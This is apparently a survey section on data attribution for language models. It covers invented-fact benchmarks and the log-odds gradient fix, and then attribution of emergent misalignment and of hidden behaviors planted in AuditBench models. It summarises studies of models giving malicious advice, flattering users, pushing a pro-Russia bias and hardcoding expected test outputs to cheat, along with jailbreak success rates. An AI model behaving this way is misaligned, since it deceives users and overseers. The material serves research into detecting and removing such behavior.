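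## Attribution tests in which the responsible documents are known

Nobody knows which passages taught Cohere's models to calculate slopes, so the ranking of those passages cannot be checked. Two studies from late 2026 avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, so that only the documents stating those facts could explain its answers. Sindlinger and colleagues removed real grammar and real facts from pretraining data and checked what the model could no longer do. Both studies show how much a document's influence score depends on things other than what it teaches, though neither compares descriptions with demonstrations.

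### Invented functions and sorting rules

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of invented knowledge. One kind consists of functions that return the same value for every input. The researchers added the function names and values to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so these can't have appeared in its pretraining data. A typical document explains that f7 returns v7 for any integer and shows this for inputs such as −91 and 648. The test prompt is "The output of f7(67) is", and the model has to supply v7. No document about f7 contains the phrase "the output of" or any input from 1 to 100, the range used in the tests.

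The other kind consists of rules for sorting objects at a depot. Each object has four properties, and one of them determines whether it goes to the Cedar or Birch queue. For example, a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, however torn or heavy it is. The test prompt describes a "valise" with a combination of properties, and neither the word nor the combination appears in the training documents.

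The main experiments used 50 functions or 50 rules, with up to 50 documents on each. With five or more documents per function, the models answered every question correctly. On the rules, their accuracy rose from 69 percent with three documents per rule to 96 percent with 50.

The researchers then measured recall. If a function has 50 documents, recall is the share of them that appear among the 50 documents ranked highest for a question about that function. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02. EK-FAC's recall was 0.70 with one document per function and 0.45 with fifty. The recall of TRAK, which compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. No gradient-based method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules.

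The compression explains much of TRAK's drop, because recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 in a version that kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so each document was repeated 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were fifty. Fewer repetitions, and not only more paraphrases, may therefore have lowered recall. Yu and colleagues say that the number of facts matters less than the number of documents about each, but with ten documents per function, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 for 50 functions to 0.22 for 100.

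A recall of 0.45 still puts about 22 of the 50 documents in the top 50. That is plenty for an investigator who wants to know whether a behavior has a source in the data, but much less useful to a developer who wants to delete all 300 paraphrases about Pangolin.

### One-line distractors

In a harder version of the function task, Yu and colleagues added a one-line document, which they call a lexical distractor, for every document about a function. For example, "The output of g7(23) is v7" copies the test prompt's format and ends in the right value but concerns a different function. The distractors reduced TRAK's recall to zero and EK-FAC's average recall from 0.59 to 0.06. When the researchers compared the documents about a function only with the distractors for the same question, no gradient-based method ranked the real sources higher more often than chance.

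A distractor is almost a demonstration. It has the same form as the query and the right output, but the wrong function. The equivalent for Pangolin would be a transcript in which another chatbot answers in German. The result suggests that such a transcript could outrank the English sentence from which the model learned about Pangolin.

A high score for a distractor isn't necessarily an error, though. A line ending in "is v7" probably makes v7 slightly more likely after a similar prompt, and influence functions estimate such small changes. But the models clearly didn't need the distractors, since accuracy without them was perfect from five documents per function upward, while accuracy with them ranged from 78 to 99 percent. The scores may be right about this small change and still mislead anyone who wants to know which documents the answer came from.

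Two details of the scoring help explain why the distractors did so well. Yu and colleagues average a document's loss over its tokens, and the distractors have about 12 tokens while the real sources have about 240, so averaging dilutes the few relevant tokens in a real source far more. Summing the token losses instead raised EK-FAC's recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44. TRAK also multiplies each score by one minus the model's average probability for the document's tokens. The models had almost memorized the real sources, so this weight was below 0.01 for those documents and close to 0.2 for the distractors. Removing the weight raised TRAK's average recall from zero to 0.24.

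In this benchmark, the documents in the query's format happen to be the shorter ones. In the Pangolin data, the descriptions are single sentences and the transcripts are longer, so averaging over tokens would favor the descriptions.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in a more realistic test in *DATE-LM*. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and used attribution to find them, with other unsafe examples as queries. They then added examples in which the assistant refuses an unsafe request. EK-FAC's score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, fell from 0.57 to 0.31 for one small model and from 0.61 to 0.33 for another. The score for Wildguard, a classifier that judges the text itself, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82).

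Refusals should make unsafe replies less likely, so an accurate method would give them negative scores and rank them at the bottom. Instead, many ranked near the top. The refusals in Meinke and Evans's medical task would pose the same problem.

### The missing factor of 1 − p

To explain the low recall, Yu and colleagues examined individual tokens. A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so its influence score can also be split by token. Only a few tokens in each document carry the fact, and after training the model already predicts many of them confidently. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, gives such tokens almost no gradient.

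To see why, suppose that the next token in a document is y and that the model gives it probability p. The model computes a number z_i, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities p_i. Cross-entropy is −log p, and its derivatives are

−(1 − p) with respect to z_y, and p_i with respect to every other z_i.

The proposed replacement is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). Written in logits, it equals −z_y plus the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_i) over all tokens except y. Its derivatives are therefore

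−1 with respect to z_y, and p_i / (1 − p) with respect to every other z_i.

Multiplying the second pair by (1 − p) gives the first. The parameters affect both losses only through the logits, so the chain rule carries the same factor over to the full gradients:

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds).

For any one token, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. If the model gives v7 a probability of 99 percent, cross-entropy shrinks that token's contribution to a hundredth. An ordinary word with a probability of 50 percent keeps half of its contribution. The tokens that state the fact therefore count less toward the score as the model learns the fact better.

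The researchers made two changes. They used log-odds gradients for the training documents, and they scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one condition with distractors and 50 documents per function, a plain dot product between gradients had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00.

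The next table gives recall before and after both changes, averaged over different numbers of documents. TRAK can't be split by token, so its only change is dropping the extra weight.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Plain dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
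| TRAK | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across the three tasks, the gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product. TrackStar still fails with distractors, perhaps because normalizing each document's gradient gives short documents more weight. Yu and colleagues have not checked this explanation. The sorting rules remain difficult for every gradient-based method.

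The repaired log-odds score also no longer estimates the effect of adding one more copy of a document to training, which is what an influence function is meant to estimate. That effect is very small for a memorized document, so the ordinary score should be low. The log-odds score may be closer to what the document contributed before the model had learned it. That contribution is more useful for tracing where a behavior came from, but this reading of the score is an interpretation that the derivation doesn't establish.

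Choosing how many tokens to keep is also difficult. The sorting rules needed more tokens than the functions did, and a developer who doesn't know the true sources has no direct way to find the best number. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* reports that most attribution methods are sensitive to at least some settings of this kind.

The models were also unusual. Fine-tuning lowered their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, from 50 percent to between 20 and 34 percent. Every answer was a single token. On the function task, the scores also leave out the embeddings of the new tokens, which the model learned during fine-tuning and may hold part of each fact.

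The repair's most important limitation for descriptions is that it works largely by finding the answer inside the document. With log-odds gradients, the value a function returns appeared among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens 5 to 11 times as often as chance would predict. In the sorting task, the words "Cedar" and "Birch" rose in the same way, and one document moved from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. The repair can find a whole German reply in a transcript, but only the word "German" in an English sentence about Pangolin. It might therefore increase the lead of demonstrations over descriptions, though nobody appears to have tested this.

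### Rules and worked cases on the same page

The seven genres of function documents do not cleanly separate descriptions from applications, although a mathematical treatment would be expected to mostly state the rule, and a test file or an interactive session to mostly apply it. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the documents, to show every function on four given inputs and to present the fact in at least two forms. One cheat sheet begins with a table of inputs and results, followed by a sentence stating that the function returns v7 regardless of the input. It also includes code and a worked question and answer.

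The sorting documents mix description and demonstration even more uniformly. Each lists eight cases with their outcomes and then states the rule in words. Every document in the benchmark therefore both describes and applies what it teaches. Yu and colleagues do not report scores by genre, or separate scores for rules and cases.

Their sorting documents would still suit such a comparison. An investigator could add up the token scores separately for the eight cases and for the statement of the rule. Both parts would have the same subject and the same number of repetitions in training, which is rarely true of descriptions and demonstrations in real data. However, the rule always follows the cases, so the model may use them to predict "Birch" in the rule with confidence. Cross-entropy would then give the rule a low score because of its position. Putting the rule first in half of the documents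 would solve this.

### When the stated sources hardly matter

Yu and colleagues also tested their changes on real facts, using FTRACE-TREX, a dataset whose annotations identify the training examples that state each fact. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on about 1.6 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. Each attribution method then selected 11,522 examples to remove, the same number that the annotations listed for all 50 facts. The researchers retrained the model without those examples and measured how far accuracy fell from its usual 86 percent.

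| Examples removed | Share of annotated sources removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated sources | 100% | 9 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC with both changes | 28% | 46 |

Deleting every example that states the facts reduced accuracy only a little, while deleting a set chosen by EK-FAC, most of which doesn't state them, cut it by more than half. This confirms that the log-odds correction is useful outside the invented tasks, although keeping only the top tokens made little difference here. It also shows that the sources a reader would pick out can be poor guides to what the model depends on. Chang and colleagues' earlier comparison of BM25 and TrackStar suggested the same.

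Removing the set chosen by EK-FAC with both changes also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 14 points, while removing the annotated sources lowered it by only 1 point. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the top-ranked examples teach the model what kind of answer a relation calls for. The demonstrations by auxiliary chatbots in the Pangolin experiments may have worked similarly.

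BM25's near-perfect recall on the invented tasks is also less impressive than it looks, because the name f7 appears in the question and in every document about f7, which makes it an ideal keyword. Jiao and colleagues reduced this advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft. BM25 then found 24 to 31 percent of the sources in its top 50 across their three models. Normalized gradients found 49 to 63 percent, and EK-FAC, which they ran only on the two smaller models, found 47 and 49 percent. But on the largest model, a plain dot product did worse than BM25.

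Earlier studies disagreed about whether influence functions are better than word search, and differences in word overlap probably explain much of the disagreement. Neither benchmark includes a case like the Latent AI test, in which the model must combine two documents, one of which shares no keywords with the prompt.

### Removing grammar and facts from pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used ordinary text instead of invented facts. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, first on the full text and then on the text without the sentences that had a particular property. The properties were four points of English grammar and a set of facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. A model passes a grammar test if it assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", than to an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself".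 To pass a fact test, it must rank the right answer above every listed alternative in three different wordings.

The researchers ran attribution on the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences should be responsible for those correct answers. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among the removed ones. The table gives the best result among their three treatments of curvature, for the models trained on the most text. It also shows how many queries each model got right that the other got wrong.

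| Property | Right only with full data | Right only with filtered data | Removed sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 52 | 30 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 261 | 158 | 26% |

K-FAC gave the best results for all four kinds of grammar, and TrackStar did best for facts. Even the lowest percentages for facts are far above chance, because only a few of the more than five million sentences searched mention both parts of a given fact.

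The middle columns suggest that the facts are a less reliable test than the grammar. In the general corpus, the filtered model lost 52 facts but gained 30 that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between answers. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for instance, can make "Prague" more likely as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may also have contributed, since each condition had a single training run and the two models saw their data in different orders. If so, some of the 52 losses were also accidental, and the removed sentences were not the correct attribution for those queries.

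Many facts also survived the filtering. The researchers had removed all the sentences they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, and also sentences that mentioned only one part if its name was fairly rare. The full model knew 113 of the facts well supported in the general corpus, and the filtered model still got 61 of them right. For Wikipedia, it still got 398 out of 659 right. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but a developer who deleted every description of a behavior could plausibly find that the model still shows it.

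### Indirect evidence in the top ten

The other sentences in the top ten were mostly related to the fact. When K-FAC ranked sentences for the Wikipedia facts, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one of the fact's two parts, for example Paris but not France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. Others expressed the right relation for the wrong place, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany, or contained a phrase like "capital of" with neither name.

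For grammar, a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both depend on the link between "boy" and a masculine pronoun. Such sentences count as misses in the table, but they may well have helped the model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study of 15 kinds of grammar in which removing the most influential indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

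The precision figures are therefore a lower limit on how many of the top sentences were useful, but a fair measure of how often attribution finds the text an investigator is looking for. For a German reply from Pangolin, the equivalent of a sentence about Paris alone would be a document that mentions Pangolin but not its language, or a page of German unrelated to chatbots. Such documents are much more common than statements linking Pangolin to German, and could easily fill the top ten.

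Resemblance may also raise the scores independently of learning. Attribution usually found more of the removed sentences for queries that the model had learned from those sentences than for queries that it had not, but the difference was small for reflexive pronouns and wh-questions.

BM25 again did best where the property is a word. It found the sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, as expected, since the researchers had identified those sentences by searching for the pronouns. It matched the best gradient method on wh-questions and did worse on everything else.

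### Subtracting the score for a wrong output

The rankings in the table use a contrastive query. Sindlinger and colleagues score each document twice, once for the correct output and once for an incorrect output that is otherwise as similar as possible, and then subtract:

contrast(d) = score(d, correct output) − score(d, incorrect output).

A document about boys getting hurt should support "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" about equally, so most of its score cancels. A document that links "boy" to "himself" supports only the correct sentence and keeps its score. Without normalization, the subtraction is the same as using a single query, the difference between the two log-probabilities:

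contrast(d) = −(∇f₊ − ∇f₋)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d),

where f₊ and f₋ are the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect outputs. Sindlinger and colleagues normalize each gradient first, so in their results the shared part cancels only approximately.

The contrast was essential for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", where ranking by the correct sentence alone found far fewer of the removed sentences. The contrast made little difference for the other two kinds of grammar and for facts. The incorrect sentence always contributed less than the correct one because it shows only one of many possible errors.

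Behaviors have even more alternatives than sentences do. An assistant that doesn't refuse to be shut down might agree, ask why, or change the subject, and subtracting the score for each alternative would remove different documents. For Pangolin, the obvious incorrect output is an English reply with the same meaning. Subtracting the score for that reply would remove documents that are merely about rain, but a German weather forecast would still score high. To remove the forecast too, an investigator could also subtract the score for the same German reply after a prompt that names a different chatbot. The top documents should then be those that connect German with Pangolin specifically.

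This makes contrastive queries worth using for behaviors, since they need only one extra query and remove many irrelevant documents. But they don't separate descriptions from demonstrations, because both kinds of document make a German reply from Pangolin more likely than an English one. They also don't remove the advantage of a shared format, which comes from the similarity between a document's inputs to a layer and the query's. The German and English replies follow the same prompt, so their inputs are identical at the first word of the reply, and subtraction leaves the similarity unchanged.

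## Attributing broad misalignment to examples of bad advice and bad code

A model can also misbehave in ways that its training examples neither describe nor demonstrate. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on incorrect car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

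The training examples here are demonstrations, but of a different behavior from the query's. A chat about car repairs has as little in common with a plan to rob a bank as an English sentence about Pangolin has with a reply in German. In both cases, attribution has to find a connection that the model learned but the wording does not show. The comparison is imperfect because the bad advice shares the test's chat format. Some test questions are also close to the training data. One is whether it is safe to go scuba diving without training, which a model trained on bad health advice could get wrong without any broader change in character.

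Gradients pick up some of this connection. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code and collected their harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60 percent of the time in a Qwen model and 87 percent in a Mistral model, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Part of the difference may come from the secure examples, which would push a model trained on insecure code back toward its earlier behavior.

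### A direction in place of an output

An ordinary query measures the probability of particular words, so if a harmful answer mentions privacy law, documents about privacy law may score well. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the words with a direction inside the model that stands for a trait, such as "evil".

The method starts with a vector v for the trait. For most of their experiments, Kowal and colleagues used persona vectors, which earlier researchers had extracted by contrasting the model's activations under prompts that do and do not call for the trait. Next, the fine-tuned model answers a set of test questions, and a language model judges how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researchers keep the top few answers, usually five. For each answer x, they compute

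f_v(x) = v · a(x),

where a(x) is the activation at one chosen layer. This number measures how strongly the model represents the trait while processing the answer. It takes the place of the log-probability in the influence formula:

score_v(d) = −∇f_vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

A positive score means that a little more training on document d would increase the activation along v. For example, suppose the layer has only two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and a(x) = (2, 1). Then f_v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If training on d moved the activations to (2.5, 1), f_v would rise to 2.3, even if no word of the answer became more likely.

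The change also removes the parameters of the upper layers from the calculation. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the activation at layer 20 cannot depend on the layers above it. This may help, because Grosse and colleagues found that the upper layers tended to match repeated phrases.

Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper measures from the same formula. Let J_q and J_d record how the layer's activations change with each parameter, for the query and for the document. By the chain rule, ∇f_v = J_qᵀv, and the relevant part of ∇L(d) is J_dᵀg, where g is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its own activations. Ignoring curvature, the score becomes

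−vᵀ (J_q J_dᵀ) g.

The product in brackets describes how a parameter change that moves the document's activations would also move the query's. Replacing it with the identity matrix leaves −vᵀg, which doesn't involve the query. Approximating −g by the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the model's own answer to the same prompt gives a measure called projection difference. Dropping the activations on the model's own answer as well gives the vector filter.

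| Method | What it measures for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the probability of the sample answers | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the activation along v | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | How much further along v the training answer lies than the model's own | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | How far along v the training answer lies | 57 seconds |

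The times for the first two methods leave out the work of estimating the inverse curvature, so the real gap is larger.

### Removing the examples that score highest

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. In one mathematics example, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the answer gives a total of 144 instead of 72. Each dataset mixed bad and good examples equally. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on these mixtures, ranked the examples, and retrained the models on parts of the ranking. A language model rated the results from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

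Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait scores. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full mixture and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected subset.

Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions for both traits. It was the best of the four methods at finding the sources of evil in Qwen, but projection difference did better for sycophancy on the opinion and medical datasets. The vector filter worked well when the training data resembled the test, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't read as evil, so a filter that measures what the text expresses is likely to miss it. Gradient methods were more reliable on these mistakes, presumably because they estimate how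 an example affects the model.

To see what content affected the rankings, the researchers grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components, called features, that people can often interpret. Their query was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The top features for the ordinary influence function concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those for Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

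This clearly illustrates the problem with ordinary queries, but it is only one example. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top Concept Influence feature scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature for the ordinary method. That ratio means little, because one score estimates a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss. Removing whole groups also worked better with Concept Influence, which is a better sign that the groups differ in substance.

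On real data, the vector filter did best, though it needed the least compute. Fine-tuning a base Qwen2 model on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did about as well as ordinary influence functions at small fractions of the data and slightly better above 10 percent.

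### Some bad advice matters more

A classifier that reads the text can separate bad examples from good ones fairly easily. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether attribution can also rank the bad examples against each other. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and ran the same experiment with car and education advice. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 9, and counted answers below 3 as misaligned. Their attribution query contrasted misaligned answers with better answers to the same question.

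The table shows the results of retraining after removing a fifth of the career advice. Each filtering experiment was repeated with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% most influential | about 40% |
| 20% least influential | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
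| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is the safety classifier that Jiao and colleagues also used as a baseline. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good advice with bad, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. But removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard did. A method can therefore be worse at recognizing bad advice but better at finding the advice that changes the model.

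Training on small selections produced larger differences. One selection of 5 percent of the examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, higher than the rate from the full dataset, while another gave only 20 percent. The researchers also sorted the examples into ten groups by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally rose from the lowest group to the highest, so the scores were informative throughout the ranking. EK-FAC, which accounts for curvature, was only slightly better than plain cosine similarity.

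The results partly reflect how well the models learned to give bad advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for models trained on all the examples. Some examples may therefore be influential because they teach the narrow task more effectively, which then leads to broader misalignment.

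The same example could be important for one model and unimportant for another. Rankings of the examples from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. OLMo's own scores were generally the most effective for filtering OLMo's training data. Labels made for one model may therefore be unreliable for another.

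Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made an example influential. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

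The examples they printed fit this partial pattern. One of the most influential was advice to a job applicant to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential was advice to a software engineer with 14 years of experience to take a beginner's course. But absurdity can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that subtly incorrect advice made GPT-4o slightly more misaligned than obviously incorrect advice. Their grader treated satirical answers as incoherent, which may explain some of the disagreement.

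Influential examples can look even more innocent than this. Reddy and colleagues searched Tulu 3, a general fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, for those with gradients most like those of unsafe answers. Removing the top fifth reduced the success rate of one jailbreak attack on a small Qwen model from 48 to 37 percent. Removing the fifth that a language model judged least safe left the rate at 47 percent. In some parts of the dataset, the gradient method disproportionately removed arithmetic told as a story and solutions with Python errors. The researchers suggest that direct answers to simple tasks may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that they have not established this.

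These results also suggest that sorting documents into descriptions and demonstrations can fail to explain why a document matters. All of the career examples have the same format and demonstrate the same behavior, but some have a much larger effect than others.

### When removing influential examples does nothing

The success of filtering in these experiments doesn't carry over to all behaviors. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that OLMo had acquired in general fine-tuning, such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering out the examples that attribution selected often had very little effect. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) reports that the same methods did remove emergent misalignment when the training data mixed risky financial advice with ordinary chats. The results may differ because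 a narrow dataset teaches the model something new, while general fine-tuning brings out habits that many examples can trigger.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined another such behavior, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data and selected the top and bottom 2.5 percent. In one example that supposedly encouraged the behavior, the response was a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland.

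According to the scores, doubling the weight of such examples should have strengthened the behavior and deleting them should have weakened it, but the effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. The researchers then kept the selected prompts but replaced the responses with either refusals or answers. These changes moved the behavior in the intended direction, and did so more than the same changes to random examples.

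A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, shows the same contrast. The table gives OLMo2-7B's score on a set of harmful jailbreak prompts. A higher score means safer behavior, and the unmodified model scored 0.79.

| Change to the training examples | Examples that supposedly encourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Delete them | 0.78 | 0.76 |
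| Rewrite the responses as refusals | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite the responses as compliance | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Selection made little difference in the last row, but on another benchmark, HarmBench, rewriting the selected examples as compliance lowered the score to 0.42, while rewriting random examples gave 0.63. As safety improved, the model also refused harmless requests more often.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores are useful for choosing where to intervene, even when reweighting fails. This is reasonable, but it is different from attribution, because a rewritten response is a new demonstration and its effect does not show that the original response caused any misalignment.

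Epifano's experiments help separate the effect of removing bad examples from the effect of adding good ones in emergent misalignment. The training data mixed bad medical advice with ordinary chats, and the experiments intervened on a fixed quarter of the bad advice, chosen at random rather than by influence scores. The misalignment rate was 28.5 percent with the original mixture. It was 26.8 percent after deleting the chosen examples and 19.5 percent after replacing their answers with correct ones. Deleting them and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1 percent. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding good demonstrations, whether they answer the original questions or new ones.

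Descriptions have no separate prompt and response, so they can't be rewritten in exactly this way. The closest equivalent is to reverse what a description claims, as Højmark and colleagues did with claims about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer. This tests whether the model acts on such a claim, but it doesn't measure how much the original document contributed.

### Would a trait-based query treat descriptions more fairly?

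Demonstrations have an advantage in an ordinary query because they often share words and formatting with the output. Concept Influence scores a document by how much training on it strengthens an internal direction in the model, rather than by whether it makes particular output words more likely. An article saying that an assistant gives reckless advice and a chat in which it does so could both score well if they strengthen the same direction.

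There is some evidence that such directions respond to more than one kind of text. Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, which are narrated examples. It also responded to jailbreak prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona. If descriptions and demonstrations shift the model in one fixed direction, as some work on out-of-context reasoning suggests, a search for that direction should find both kinds of document.

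However, the method still depends on format. The researchers measure the activation while the model processes a chat, so the query keeps that chat's inputs. Choosing a trait changes the query's gradients at each layer's output but not these inputs, so a chat transcript still has an advantage over a news article because its inputs are more similar to the query's.

The vector filter avoids this problem because it never compares a document with a chat. But it has a more serious problem, because text about a trait can activate the direction without teaching the model to show the trait. A newspaper report condemning a fraudster may activate a manipulation direction as strongly as the fraudster's own speech. The filter assumes that whatever moves the activations on the document will also move them when the model answers a user, and for descriptions this is the most doubtful step. Concept Influence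 estimates that step instead of assuming it, so it should handle such a report better.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this objection in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified 23 features that could make open-weight models misaligned when artificially increased. For each feature, they ranked a million web pages by the feature's average activation, much as the vector filter does. The top pages included fan pages about villains, accounts of abuse and opinion posts, so the ranking mixed narrated examples with commentary.

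Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 pages strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, but training on these human-written pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. For three of the features, the researchers paired pages with suitable user prompts and cleaned up the text while preserving its content. The most misaligned of the resulting models gave misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time, and 32 percent of its answers were incoherent. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and responses inspired by the same pages. Training on these produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8 percent, with 5 percent of answers incoherent.

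A document can therefore strengthen a trait's direction without producing the behavior, which is a problem for both Concept Influence and the vector filter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona the model has already learned to its role as an assistant. A description that names the assistant could also do this, but a web page about a villain does not.

The study doesn't settle how descriptions compare with demonstrations, because the successful examples differed from the web pages in structure and authorship. It also tested what the pages would do in fine-tuning, not what they had done in pretraining. Kowal and colleagues trained only on question-and-answer data or conversations. Nobody appears to have published a trait-based query on matched descriptions and demonstrations.

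A useful control would include articles stating that an assistant never gives reckless advice alongside articles stating that it always does. Both sets would mention the trait equally often, so the vector filter might rank them similarly. Concept Influence should give them different scores if they change the model in different ways. Checking whether the scores match the assistant's behavior would still require retraining on each set.

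## One behavior taught by synthetic documents or by sample conversations

A fair test of whether attribution can separate descriptions from demonstrations needs two models that learned the same behavior, one from each kind of text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides such models, although it released them so that researchers could compare tools for discovering what is wrong with a model. It contains 56 language models with 14 hidden behaviors, four models for each. Some of the models flatter every user, some subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the outputs that the tests expect. For each behavior, two models learned it from documents that describe it and two from conversations that demonstrate it.

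### Forty thousand documents or three thousand conversations

All 56 models start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, made by a fictional company called Nexus Research.

The document route is synthetic document fine-tuning, or further training on generated articles, reports and letters that present a chosen claim as true. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the behavior in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts describing how the behavior appears. Its instructions were to state the behavior explicitly in every fact and keep background to a minimum. Claude 3.5 Haiku then used this material to write 40,000 documents per behavior. The procedure comes from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which found that such documents implant a belief more strongly if they agree with each other and support the claim directly, and that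 their realism matters much less.

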